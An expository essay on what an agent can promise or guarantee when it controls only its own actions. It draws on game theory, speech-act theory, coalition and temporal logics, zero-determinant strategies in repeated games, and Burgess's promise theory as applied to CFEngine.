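# What an agent can promise when it controls only its own actions

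## Agents, outcomes and promises

When several agents act in the same place, each chooses its own actions, but the outcome depends on what all of them do. One way to cope with this is for an agent to promise what it will do, so that the others can plan around it. Game theorists, philosophers of language and designers of multi-agent software have all studied how much such a promise can cover, mostly using different terms.

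A driver approaching an intersection can signal a left turn. *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2023) points out that a car could share other facts, such as its fuel level, its maintenance history or how impatient its driver is, but that for safety others mostly need to know which road it will take out of the intersection. The turn is the driver's own action, so the driver can promise it. The driver can't promise that there will be no collision, because even if the car waits at the line and avoids the cross traffic, the car behind can still run into it.

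Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua worked on safety rules at the company Mobileye. In their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They give the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which has no absolutely safe action because another car can steer into it whatever it does. They therefore dismissed as infeasible the claim that a self-driving car will never be in an accident, and aimed to guarantee that it will never be part of the cause of one.

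In game theory, an agent, or player, is anything that chooses among actions of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* counts a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as agents, whether or not they deliberate consciously, as long as they took one action when another was available. A strategy is a plan for what the agent does in every situation it may meet, such as "wait if a car is already in the intersection, otherwise go". If everyone moves once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is a single action.

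Call the agents 1 to n and their actions a₁ to aₙ. The outcome is then a function of the whole list:

o = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

If chance plays a part, the function takes it as an additional argument. Local control means that agent i chooses only aᵢ. The other agents choose the rest of the list, which game theorists write as a₋ᵢ. Most problems with promises arise because an agent usually wants something to be true of o but can deliver only aᵢ on its own.

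A payoff is a number that represents how an agent ranks an outcome. In the simplest games, only the order of the payoffs matters. Osborne (2002), in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of a player whose payoffs from three outcomes are 1, 2 and 10. These payoffs show only that she prefers the third outcome to the second and the second to the first, so the large gap between 2 and 10 has no meaning. The sizes matter once agents weigh probabilities or add up payoffs over many rounds.

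### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game of this kind goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they were interested in games whose players cannot make binding agreements, and early in 1950 they had two colleagues play one a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. Staying silent is the cooperative move, and confessing, which helps convict the other prisoner, is defection. In the table below, Row's payoff is listed first and Column's second.

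| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the others. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so Row's best reply is to defect. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the best reply is again to defect. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for Row, who can work this out without knowing Column's payoffs. The same reasoning applies to Column.

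A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one per player, in which each action is a best reply to the rest. In symbols, a* is an equilibrium if uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action aᵢ open to that player, where uᵢ is the player's payoff. Of the four cells, only mutual defection is an equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one defects, the other gains 1 by defecting too. If both defect, either loses 1 by switching. Mutual defection gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

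The definition changes one player's action at a time and holds the others fixed. Osborne notes that it does not consider joint deviations by groups. Two players at 1, 1 need a joint deviation to reach 3, 3. Row can promise to cooperate but cannot promise 3, 3, because that outcome also depends on Column's choice. A promise by itself does not change the payoffs either. If Column believes Row and cooperates, Row still gets 5 for breaking the promise and 3 for keeping it.

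In other games, a player's best reply depends on what the others do. In the stag hunt, which Osborne takes from a remark by Rousseau, two hunters get 2 each if both go after the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 regardless, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Each hunter's best reply is to match the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Each hunter therefore has good reason to ask what the other will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the answer would make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs in the table.

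Osborne reports an experiment in which 78% of subjects defected in the last ten of twenty rounds against changing opponents. In face-to-face games where the players could talk, the rate tended to be lower, from 29% to 70% depending on what kind of talk the experimenters allowed. This seems to be some evidence that talking affects how people play even when what they say isn't binding. But Osborne considers the results inconclusive, partly because some designs may have given subjects preferences other than those in the table.

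### Predictions, promises and guarantees

People use the same words about the future for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours, and each has a roof to repair. If Ann looks at Ben's roof and tells him "Your roof will be done by Sunday", she is making a prediction. If it turns out false, she was wrong, but she has not let anyone down. If she plans to help Ben on Saturday and tells nobody, she has an intention, and she can drop it that morning without owing him an explanation.

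When Ann tells Ben, "I will work on your roof on Saturday", she makes a promise. The University of Edinburgh's *Language as action* summarises the philosopher John Searle's conditions for promising: Ben would prefer to have the help, it is not clear that Ann would have come anyway, she intends to come, and by speaking she takes on an obligation to come. Course notes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University explain that the act must also be in the future and be Ann's own, so a statement about what somebody else will do does not fit Searle's rule. Ann owes the work to Ben in particular, and she was free not to promise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises singles out both features of the obligation. If Ann never intended to come, she has still made a promise, but an insincere one.

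A threat is also about the speaker's own future act, but one the hearer does not want. "If you skip my roof, I will take back my ladder" is a threat. "I promise I will hit you", an example from the same course notes, is also a threat, even though it uses the verb "promise".

In game theory, an agent commits to an action by making it impossible to back out, or by making itself worse off if it does. The usual example is Cortez. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships where the Aztecs could see it. Both sides then knew that his soldiers could not retreat, so he did not need to promise anyone that they would stand and fight. Ann can turn a promise into a commitment by leaving a deposit that Ben keeps if she stays at home. The turn signal is a borderline case. Zhang and colleagues call it a credible commitment, but a driver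 who signals left can still go straight on, and if the driver loses nothing by doing so, the signal is only a promise.

A guarantee is a property of the outcome that holds if the agent acts in a certain way, whatever the others do. Strict guarantees are scarce on the road, and useful ones nearly always carry a stated assumption about other people. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the case of one car that follows another in a single lane. The rear car will not hit the front car if it brakes properly and the gap d at the start satisfies

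d > max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration before it responds, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. Hasuo cites sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. With these values, if both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the gap has to exceed about 34 metres. The guarantee then holds whatever the front car does within its braking limit. Hasuo excludes the possibility that a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly. The guarantee also covers only the car in front, and the rear car's driver can do very little about whoever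 is following.

### The parts of a social commitment

People who build multi-agent systems need a record of who owes what to whom. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh (1999) writes each commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Agent x, the debtor, owes it to agent y, the creditor, to bring about p. G is the group in which they deal with each other, such as a marketplace, and its norms settle their disputes.

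Singh calls p the discharge condition, which can be confusing because in everyday speech the condition of a promise is its "if" part. In a later paper, *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh represents the "if" part separately as r, writing C(r, u) for a debtor's commitment to bring about u if r holds, as in "if you pay, I will deliver the goods". An unconditional promise is the special case in which r is always true. Singh also distinguishes commitments to act from claims about facts, which are easy to mix up in practice. For example, a stock quote can be a claim about the price or a commitment to sell at that price.

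The 1999 definition has no deadline, because Singh left time out for simplicity. This leaves a gap, since a merchant who has promised delivery with no date can always say that the goods are on their way. Zhang and colleagues include a time in their model, where the debtor, whom they call the provider, undertakes to bring about something the creditor wants, such as an open door, by time step T with at least a stated probability. With a deadline added, a complete social commitment might be that the merchant (debtor) owes the customer (creditor) a delivery by noon on Friday (deadline) if the customer pays (condition).

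Singh treats social commitments as generally revocable, unlike Cortez's, and holds that the clauses for revoking them matter as much as the conditions for satisfying them. The debtor can cancel a commitment, subject to the group's policies. The creditor or the group can release the debtor, and the commitment can pass to a new debtor or a new creditor. The formula records that x owes p to y but does not imply that y will get p, and Singh says that agents sometimes "cannot or would not" do what they have committed to.

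### Four questions about any promise

What an agent cannot do should be distinguished from what it would not do. Singh gives the example of a debtor who commits to turning the sky green. Committing only to the creditor seeing a green sky is a different commitment with different requirements. The notation allows a debtor to make the first commitment, so one has to ask of any promise whether the agent can do what it promises at all, and whether it could do so if the other agents were unhelpful.

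An agent who is able to keep a promise may still be unwilling when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the standard case from Thomas Hobbes. You help me build my house in return for my promise to help with yours, and once my house is finished, I can break my word and have your labour without giving any in return. Ben faces the same risk if he repairs Ann's roof first. He knows she is able to help him afterwards, but she may not be willing to.

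Promises also differ in how easily others can check whether they were kept. Ben can see whether Ann turned up on Saturday. He would find it harder to check a promise that she would do her best, or a promise that a door will be open by noon with probability 0.9, because the door could be shut at noon even if the provider did everything right.

Even when agents keep their promises and can check that others do too, the result may still not be what anybody wanted. Two drivers who each promise to let the other go first can both keep their word and never leave the intersection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prove that there will be no accidents if every car follows the rules they proposed. In Hasuo's account, the proof that one car is safe assumes that the other cars behave responsibly, and a further proof has to show that this car behaves responsibly too, so that the others can rely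 on it.

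## What one agent can guarantee alone

The safest promise is one that an agent can keep however unhelpful everybody else turns out to be. To state this exactly, let X be a set of outcomes, for example all the outcomes in which a certain door is open at noon. Agent i can guarantee X if it has an action aᵢ that puts the outcome in X for every combination of the others' actions:

there is an aᵢ such that, for all a₋ᵢ, f(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∈ X

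The order of the two clauses matters. The agent has to settle on one action, and that action has to work against everything the others might do. It is easier to have a suitable reply to each thing they might do:

for all a₋ᵢ, there is an aᵢ such that f(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∈ X

Matching pennies shows that the two conditions differ. Two players each put down a coin without seeing the other's. Player 1 wins if the coins show the same face, and player 2 wins if they differ. Whichever face player 2 chooses, player 1 would win by choosing the same one. But player 1 has to choose without seeing player 2's coin, and neither heads nor tails is sure to win. Player 2 can't guarantee a win either. So an agent may be unable to guarantee X even when the others can't guarantee to prevent it.

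Game theorists call the power to guarantee X α-effectivity. The weaker power, β-effectivity, means having a reply that achieves X for each thing the others might do. An agent that sees the others' choices before it acts can turn β-effectivity into α-effectivity. For example, player 1 could always win by copying player 2's coin if it could see that coin first.

### Effectivity functions and coalition logic

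Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions in 1982 to study voting in committees. An effectivity function E lists, for each group C, every set of outcomes that C can guarantee if its members choose their actions together. X ∈ E(C) means that C can keep the outcome inside X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) takes its example from the Treaty of Rome, which set up the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of these 17 votes. If France voted no, the other five still had 13, so neither France nor any smaller country could block a proposal alone. Each country's E therefore contains only the set of all outcomes, which means that the country could guarantee only that there would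 be some result. France and Belgium together could block a proposal, since the others had only 11 votes. Luxembourg could not affect the result even as a member of a group, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never total 11, the only total at which its vote would matter.

Luxembourg still had complete control over how it voted. Whether this counts as a guarantee depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If an outcome includes only whether the proposal passed, Luxembourg could guarantee nothing of interest, but if it also includes how everyone voted, Luxembourg could guarantee its own no vote. The encyclopedia does not treat either description as the right one, since the choice depends on what one wants to know.

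*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) turns effectivity functions into a logic, in which [C]φ means "the group C can guarantee that φ is true". The formulas describe a set of states, and each state has a game whose outcomes are also states. Five rules govern what groups can guarantee. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini) lists them as follows.

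- Whoever can guarantee X can guarantee any larger set that contains X.
- Every group can guarantee that some outcome or other occurs.
- No group can guarantee the impossible.
- Unless the rules of the game already exclude X, all the players together can guarantee X.
- If two groups have no member in common, and one can guarantee X and the other Y, then together they can guarantee that the outcome lies in both X and Y.

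Pauly claimed that any effectivity function that obeys these rules describes some game. Goranko and his co-authors found that this is false for some functions with infinitely many outcomes. In their counterexample, the outcomes are the natural numbers, and a single player can force the outcome into any infinite set. The rules of the game alone are supposed to guarantee that the outcome is in every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. In a real game, the smallest set guaranteed to contain the outcome is the set of all outcomes that some combination of actions produces. The counterexample has no smallest guaranteed set, because removing one more number from any such set leaves another guaranteed set. The correction does not change the axioms of coalition logic or affect games with finitely many outcomes.

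### Guarantees over time

Coalition logic describes what players can guarantee one step ahead, but promises often concern longer stretches, such as keeping a door shut all night. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman present a logic for these longer promises in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (ATL). *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) describes ATL as coalition logic plus "always" and "until". In ATL, a strategy assigns a move to every sequence of states that may have occurred so far. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if the players in A have strategies that make ψ hold in every course of events that can follow, whatever the other players do.

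One of their examples is a railway crossing. The train can stay outside or ask to enter, and the controller can grant the request, deny it or delay the decision. Once the train has permission, it can enter or give the permission up. If the train starts outside, the controller can guarantee that the train never enters by denying every request. Neither can guarantee alone that the train does enter, because the train may never ask and the controller may never agree. Together they can guarantee it in three moves.

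The logic also makes it harder to mistake a possibility for a guarantee. Engineers checking the memory system of the Gigamax multiprocessor wanted to know that no processor could get permanently locked out of a memory cell. They wrote the requirement in an older logic, where it meant only that each processor would eventually get access if all the processors cooperated. Alur and his co-authors call this collaborative possibility. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access no matter what the others do, which they call adversarial possibility. Adversarial possibility still holds when the component is built into a larger system, while collaborative possibility may not.

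Another of their examples also concerns who looks first. A process sets a variable x and its environment sets a variable y. In the first version, the environment picks y independently of the process's simultaneous choice of x. In the second, the environment can make the new value of y depend on the new value of x within the same step. Exactly the same sequences of states can occur in both versions, but the environment has a strategy that keeps x and y equal at all times only in the second. A complete list of what can happen is therefore not enough to determine what an agent can guarantee, because that also depends on what the agent can observe before it moves.

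A computer can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula, if every player sees the whole state. Alur and colleagues show that no algorithm can settle every case when players see only part of the state.

The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT, to analyse what it is for an agent to bring something about. An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every future that its present choice leaves open. This matches the definition of a guarantee, except that STIT describes the choice the agent is making, while coalition logic and ATL describe choices it could make. In a version that John Horty worked out with Belnap, the agent must also have had a choice that would not have guaranteed φ. Without this condition, everyone would always be seeing to it that the sun rises tomorrow,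 and anyone who promised a sunrise could claim to have brought it about.

### When guarantees meet

Boolean games are convenient for studying what happens when several agents have guarantees at once. *Effectivity functions and efficient coalitions in Boolean games* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang, 2012) defines such a game by a set of true-or-false variables, each belonging to exactly one player. A player acts by setting its own variables, and its goal is a formula that may also include other players' variables.

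De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues, in *Formalizing Commitment-Based Deals in Boolean Games*, give an example with four nations. Nation i sets dᵢ to true if it disarms and to false if it keeps its arms. Their most important goals are:

| Nation | Goal | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₂ ∨ (¬d₁ ∧ ¬d₃) | 2 disarms, or 1 and 3 both keep their arms |
| 2 | d₁ ∧ d₂ | 1 and 2 both disarm |
| 3 | ¬d₁ ∧ ¬d₂ ∧ ¬d₃ ∧ ¬d₄ | everyone keeps their arms |
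| 4 | d₁ ∧ d₂ ∧ d₃ ∧ d₄ | everyone disarms |

None of the four nations can guarantee its own goal. If nation 1 disarms, for example, it fails when nation 2 stays armed. If it stays armed, it fails when nation 2 also stays armed and nation 3 disarms. Nation 2 can guarantee nation 1's goal by disarming. Every nation can also guarantee that at least one nation misses its goal, because it can prevent nation 3's goal by disarming or nation 4's by staying armed.

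Separate agents' guarantees can never contradict each other. Suppose nation 1 could guarantee an outcome in the set X, nation 2 could guarantee one in the set Y, and no outcome belonged to both sets. If each nation took the action that secures its set, the outcome would lie in X, because nation 1's action works whatever nation 2 does, and in Y for the same reason. No such outcome exists, so at least one of the nations could not have had its guarantee.

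This argument assumes that every combination of the agents' actions is possible, so no agent can remove another's options by acting at the same moment. STIT theorists state this as an axiom. It holds even when two drivers each seem able to take the last parking space. A full description of the case includes what happens if both try, so neither driver can guarantee getting the space. So if two agents promise outcomes that cannot both occur, at least one has promised more than it can guarantee.

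But a single agent's guarantees can conflict. Nation 1 can guarantee d₁ and can guarantee ¬d₁, but not both at once. Some conflicts are harder to see. De Clercq and colleagues give an example that amounts to an agent with three switches. It promises one party that the first and second switches will be in different positions, another that the second and third will differ, and a third party that the first and third will. The agent can keep any two of these promises but not all three, because each switch has only two positions. An agent that checks its promises one at a time, or even in pairs, may therefore still have to break one.

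Groups can guarantee more than their members can separately. Neither nation 1 nor nation 2 can guarantee d₁ ∧ d₂ alone, but together they can, and this outcome meets both their goals. Bonzon and colleagues call a group efficient if it can guarantee the goals of all its members. Adding a member can make an efficient group inefficient. Nation 3 wants everyone armed, so the three nations together cannot guarantee all their goals. Nations 1 and 2 must both act to bring about d₁ ∧ d₂, so whether they actually disarm depends on what each promises in return for the other's move.

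In Boolean games, a group's power consists entirely of its members' guarantees put together. Nation 1 guarantees d₁, nation 2 guarantees d₂, and d₁ ∧ d₂ follows. In other games, some of the group's power does not follow from the separate guarantees at all. Goranko and colleagues use a game in which two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

| | 2 goes to Bach | 2 goes to Stravinsky |
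|---|---|---|
| **1 goes to Bach** | together at Bach | apart |
| **1 goes to Stravinsky** | apart | together at Stravinsky |

Player 1 can guarantee "together at Bach or apart" by going to Bach, and so can player 2. If both go to Bach, they meet, so the pair can guarantee "together at Bach". But this doesn't follow from the two individual guarantees, because the outcomes do not record who went where. If each player could instead say "I will be at Bach", the two statements together would imply that they meet.

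### Security levels

When outcomes have payoffs, one can ask for the highest payoff a player can guarantee. This is its security level. For each of its actions, the player finds the worst payoff that the others could leave it with, and then it takes the action whose worst payoff is highest:

security level of i = max over aᵢ of ( min over a₋ᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) )

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates may get 0, while one who defects gets at least 1. The security level is therefore 1, the same as the equilibrium payoff.

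The security level and the equilibrium payoff can differ. In the stag hunt, a hunter can guarantee only a hare, so the security level is again 1, but each hunter gets 2 at the equilibrium where both hunt the stag. A hunter can honestly promise their family a hare, but needs some reason to count on the other hunter before promising a share of a stag.

Suppose the winner at matching pennies gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Either face can lose, so a player who makes a fixed choice can guarantee only −1. Choosing at random can guarantee a higher expected payoff. If player 1 shows heads with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q − 1 against heads and 1 − 2q against tails. The lower of these is highest at q = ½, where player 1's expected payoff is 0 whatever player 2 does.

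This raises the guaranteed expectation from −1 to 0, but player 1 may still lose any particular game. Over a hundred games, player 1 can promise an average payoff between −0.2 and 0.2 with about 96% probability. The guaranteed expectation of 0 depends on keeping the coin hidden until both players have moved. If the opponent can react within the same step, as in the ATL example, randomising doesn't help and the security level returns to −1.

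### Controlling an opponent's score in repeated play

When two players meet repeatedly, a player can guarantee more because it can base its moves on what happened before. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting still secures an average score of at least 1. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player can also control the other's score. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* says this seemed counter-intuitive, partly because the strategies depend only on the previous round.

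Such a memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. These are p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), with the player's own move first. Tit for tat, which always copies the opponent's last move, has the probabilities 1, 0, 1, 0.

Press and Dyson worked with a determinant that certain strategies set to zero, which is why people call them zero-determinant strategies. A simpler argument, which goes back to the mathematician Ethan Akin, counts how often the player cooperates. Let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the shares of rounds that end in each result over a very long game. The player cooperates in a share v(CC) + v(CD) of the rounds. One can also work out the same share from the strategy, by adding up how often each result occurs times the probability that the player cooperates after it. The two counts cover the same rounds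 except for the first and the last, and in a long game those don't matter. Therefore

(1 − p(CC))·v(CC) + (1 − p(CD))·v(CD) − p(DC)·v(DC) − p(DD)·v(DD) = 0

The opponent influences the shares, but nothing it does can break this equation. Its own average score s is 3·v(CC) + 5·v(CD) + 0·v(DC) + 1·v(DD). Since the shares add up to 1, the difference between s and any target c is

s − c = (3 − c)·v(CC) + (5 − c)·v(CD) + (0 − c)·v(DC) + (1 − c)·v(DD)

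The player now chooses its four probabilities so that the coefficients in the equation above are some positive number b times the coefficients here:

p(CC) = 1 − b(3 − c), p(CD) = 1 − b(5 − c), p(DC) = bc, p(DD) = b(c − 1)

Then b(s − c) = 0, so the opponent's average must be c. For these numbers to be probabilities, c must lie between 1 and 3, and b must be small enough. No other strategy could widen this range, because an opponent that always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever the player does, and one that always cooperates gets at most 3.

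Setting c = 2 and b = ⅓ gives the probabilities ⅔, 0, ⅔ and ⅓. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the player cooperates in two-thirds of the rounds, and the opponent averages ⅔ × 3 = 2. Against one that always defects, the player cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, and the opponent averages ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2.

No strategy lets the player fix its own score, because every strategy averages at most 1 against an opponent that always defects and at least 3 against one that always cooperates.

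A player can use the same method to tie the two scores together, by choosing its probabilities so that the coefficients match those of a weighted sum of both scores. In an extortionate strategy, the player's gain above 1 is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain above 1. In a generous strategy, the player's shortfall below 3 is a fixed multiple of the opponent's shortfall. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* that several familiar strategies, including tit for tat, also enforce a linear relation. The table below shows four worked examples, with the player's own average first in the last two columns.

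| Strategy | p(CC), p(CD), p(DC), p(DD) | Enforced relation | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | own = other's | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Fixing the other at 2 | ⅔, 0, ⅔, ⅓ | other's = 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Extortionate | 11/13, ½, 7/26, 0 | own − 1 = 3 × (other's − 1) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| Generous | 1, ⅛, 1, ¼ | 3 − own = 2 × (3 − other's) | 3, 3 | 0.78, 1.89 |

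Enforcing a relation between the scores doesn't determine which of the scores satisfying it the players will get. The extortionate player can promise that it will gain three times as much as its opponent, but if the opponent refuses to cooperate, both gain nothing and score 1. A player that fixes the other's score, or is generous, can even score below its own security level of 1, as the last column shows, because it gives up that guarantee to guarantee something about the other player.

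Two players can enforce relations on each other at the same time. Both guarantees must hold, so some pair of scores must satisfy both. If both play the extortionate strategy in the table, both must score 1. If each fixes the other's score at 2, both get 2, and neither can affect its own score.

This may help explain why extortion does badly in evolving populations, where extortioners increasingly meet one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones, unless they can recognise each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that generous strategies resist replacement by other strategies in all but the smallest populations.

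*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer programs, and both the extortionate and the generous programs enforced their intended relations between the two players' payoffs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. But people may resent an unfair split less when a program imposes it, so it's unclear how far this result applies to extortion by another person.

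The guarantee also applies to long-run averages and expected values. In a game of T rounds, the effects of the first and last rounds no longer cancel out exactly, so the strategy that fixes the opponent's expected average at 2 can miss by up to 3/T, or 0.03 after a hundred rounds. The strategy still allows all four outcomes in any single round. *Mitigation of block withholding attack based on zero-determinant strategy* cites work on games with noise, or mistakes, in which a player can still fix the opponent's expected payoff but has less control as the noise grows.

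### Larger groups and alliances

One player's control shrinks as the group gets larger. The usual test case is the public goods game, in which each player either keeps one unit of money or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, which is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends Press and Dyson's method to this game. It finds that a single player has less power to fix or extort the others' payoffs when the group or r is larger, and that the player still cannot fix its own payoff.

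A player can hold the others' average payoff at c only if, whatever they do, they get at least c when it cooperates and at most c when it defects. The two-player prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, since the opponent gets 3 or 5 when the player cooperates and 0 or 1 when it defects. In a large group, the condition can fail because the others' contributions to the pot can affect their payoff more than the player's own contribution does.

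Suppose r is 1.6, and count payoffs as gains over keeping one's money when nobody pays in. In a group of six, if one player pays in alone, each of the others gets 1.6/6, or about 0.27. If that player keeps its money while the other five pay in, each of them gets 8/6 − 1, or about 0.33. The others are then better off when the player defects than when it cooperates, so there is no value at which it could hold them. The same calculation for smaller groups gives these ranges:

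| Players | Averages at which one player can hold the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 6 | none |

Players can recover some of this control by forming an alliance. In 2014 Christian Hilbe and others published a theory of zero-determinant strategies for groups in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, including two simple models of alliances whose members coordinate their play. The group of six gives a rough illustration. Suppose two players always make the same move. If both contribute, each of the others gets at least 3.2/6, or about 0.53. If both keep their money, the others get at most 6.4/6 − 1, or about 0.07. The pair can therefore hold the other four at any average between 0.07 and 0.53, the same range as one player in a group of three. Neither ally can do this alone, so each depends on the other to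 keep making the agreed move.

Even then, the allies control only the average of the others' payoffs, not how it divides among them. In any round, a player who keeps the money gets exactly 1 more than a player who pays in. If one player in a group of three holds the other two at an average of 0.3, and one of them always pays in while the other never does, the one who pays in gets −0.2 and the other gets 0.8.

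## Promising one's own acts and promising other people's

Two allies in a public goods game each depend on the other's move, but each can promise only its own. This restriction is the first rule of promise theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess proposed in 2004 and later developed with Jan Bergstra. Burgess (2026) states the rule in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

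The rule follows from the theory's definitions. An agent is anything that can act or change independently, such as a person, a program or a light bulb. Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *Promise Theory*, define a promise as an intention that an agent has made known to others. Nobody outside an agent can decide what it intends, so nobody else can make its promises. This use of "promise" is much wider than the everyday one. For example, Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, count the coloured bands on a resistor as a promise that its resistance is 500 ohms, give or take 5%.

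### Offers and acceptances

Every promise has a promiser, a promisee and a body b, which states what the promise covers and how much of it. An offer from a sender S to a receiver R has a plus sign, and R's promise to accept has a minus sign:

S → R: +b₁

R → S: −b₂

The minus sign only shows direction, with R promising to take something in. R doesn't have to accept; if it did, S would be deciding R's behaviour. If both keep their promises, the overlap, b₁ ∩ b₂, passes between them.

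Suppose a dairy offers a café milk on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and the café promises to take it on Wednesdays, Fridays and Saturdays. Milk then changes hands only on the days that overlap, Wednesdays and Fridays. The overlap can also be empty. *Promise Theory* describes an airline that promises power on board, and a British passenger who finds only American sockets and, at some seats, USB. The airline kept its promise as it understood it, but she couldn't charge her phone.

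An imposition is an attempt to get an agent to do something it has not promised to accept. Requests, advice and commands are impositions, and an obligation is an imposition that carries a penalty for refusal. Burgess compares an imposition to throwing someone a ball without arranging it first. He considers impositions generally ineffective because the receiver may not notice them or have any reason to comply. That claim seems too sweeping for orders backed by force. *Promise Theory* itself accepts that most legal systems owe their stability to the threat of force, at least until people obey out of habit.

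### A chain of three agents

A conditional promise has the form +b | c, meaning "b if c". If the promiser also promises c, the two together amount to a plain promise of b. More often, c depends on somebody else. A bookshop might promise a reader a book if a courier delivers it. The reader learns very little from this, because there may not be a courier. The shop has to promise as well that it is using a courier's service. *Promise Theory* calls the combination an assisted promise and treats it as similar but not identical to an unconditional promise, since the reader can judge the courier only through the shop.

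Burgess writes out the full set of promises for such a chain. Let E stand for supplying the book and P for delivering it.

- Shop → reader: +E | P and −P. The reader will get the book if a courier delivers it, and the shop is using a courier.
- Shop → courier: +E and −P. The shop will hand over the book and use the courier's service.
- Courier → shop: +P and −E. The courier will deliver, and will take the book from the shop.
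- Courier → reader: +P | E and −E. The courier will deliver if the shop hands over the book, and is taking books from the shop.
- Reader → shop: the reader accepts the shop's assisted promise.
- Reader → courier: the reader accepts the courier's.

The shop promises only its own acts, which are to hand over the book and to use a courier. It does not promise that the courier will deliver. If the courier never made its promise to the shop, the shop has told the reader something false, and the reader is left with a condition that nobody has promised to meet. If the reader isn't at home to accept the parcel, the book goes back even though the shop and the courier both kept their promises.

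The number of promises grows roughly with the square of the number of couriers in the chain. If no agent trusts another's report of what a third has promised, every pair has to exchange promises directly. That makes 3 pairs for three agents, 10 for five and 45 for ten. Burgess notes that people often trust the chain because checking all of it would take too much work.

### CFEngine

Burgess arrived at the theory while looking for a way to describe CFEngine, a program that configures and maintains large numbers of computers. CFEngine dates from 1993, when most management systems controlled machines from a central console. With CFEngine, every computer runs its own copy of a program called cf-agent. Administrators write one policy for all the machines. It consists of proposed promises, for example that a certain file belongs to a user called fred. Each copy reads the policy and picks out the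 parts that apply to its machine at that time, since a line may apply only to, say, Windows machines on Mondays. If the machine's actual state differs from the promised one, cf-agent repairs the machine or issues a warning, depending on the policy.

The repairs are designed so that the starting point doesn't matter. If o is a repair operation, q any state of the file and q* the promised state, then

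o(q) = q* and o(q*) = q*

Running the operation again does no harm, and no central console needs a record of what went wrong. After 2004, the developers also redesigned CFEngine's language around the theory, so that every statement takes the form of a promise.

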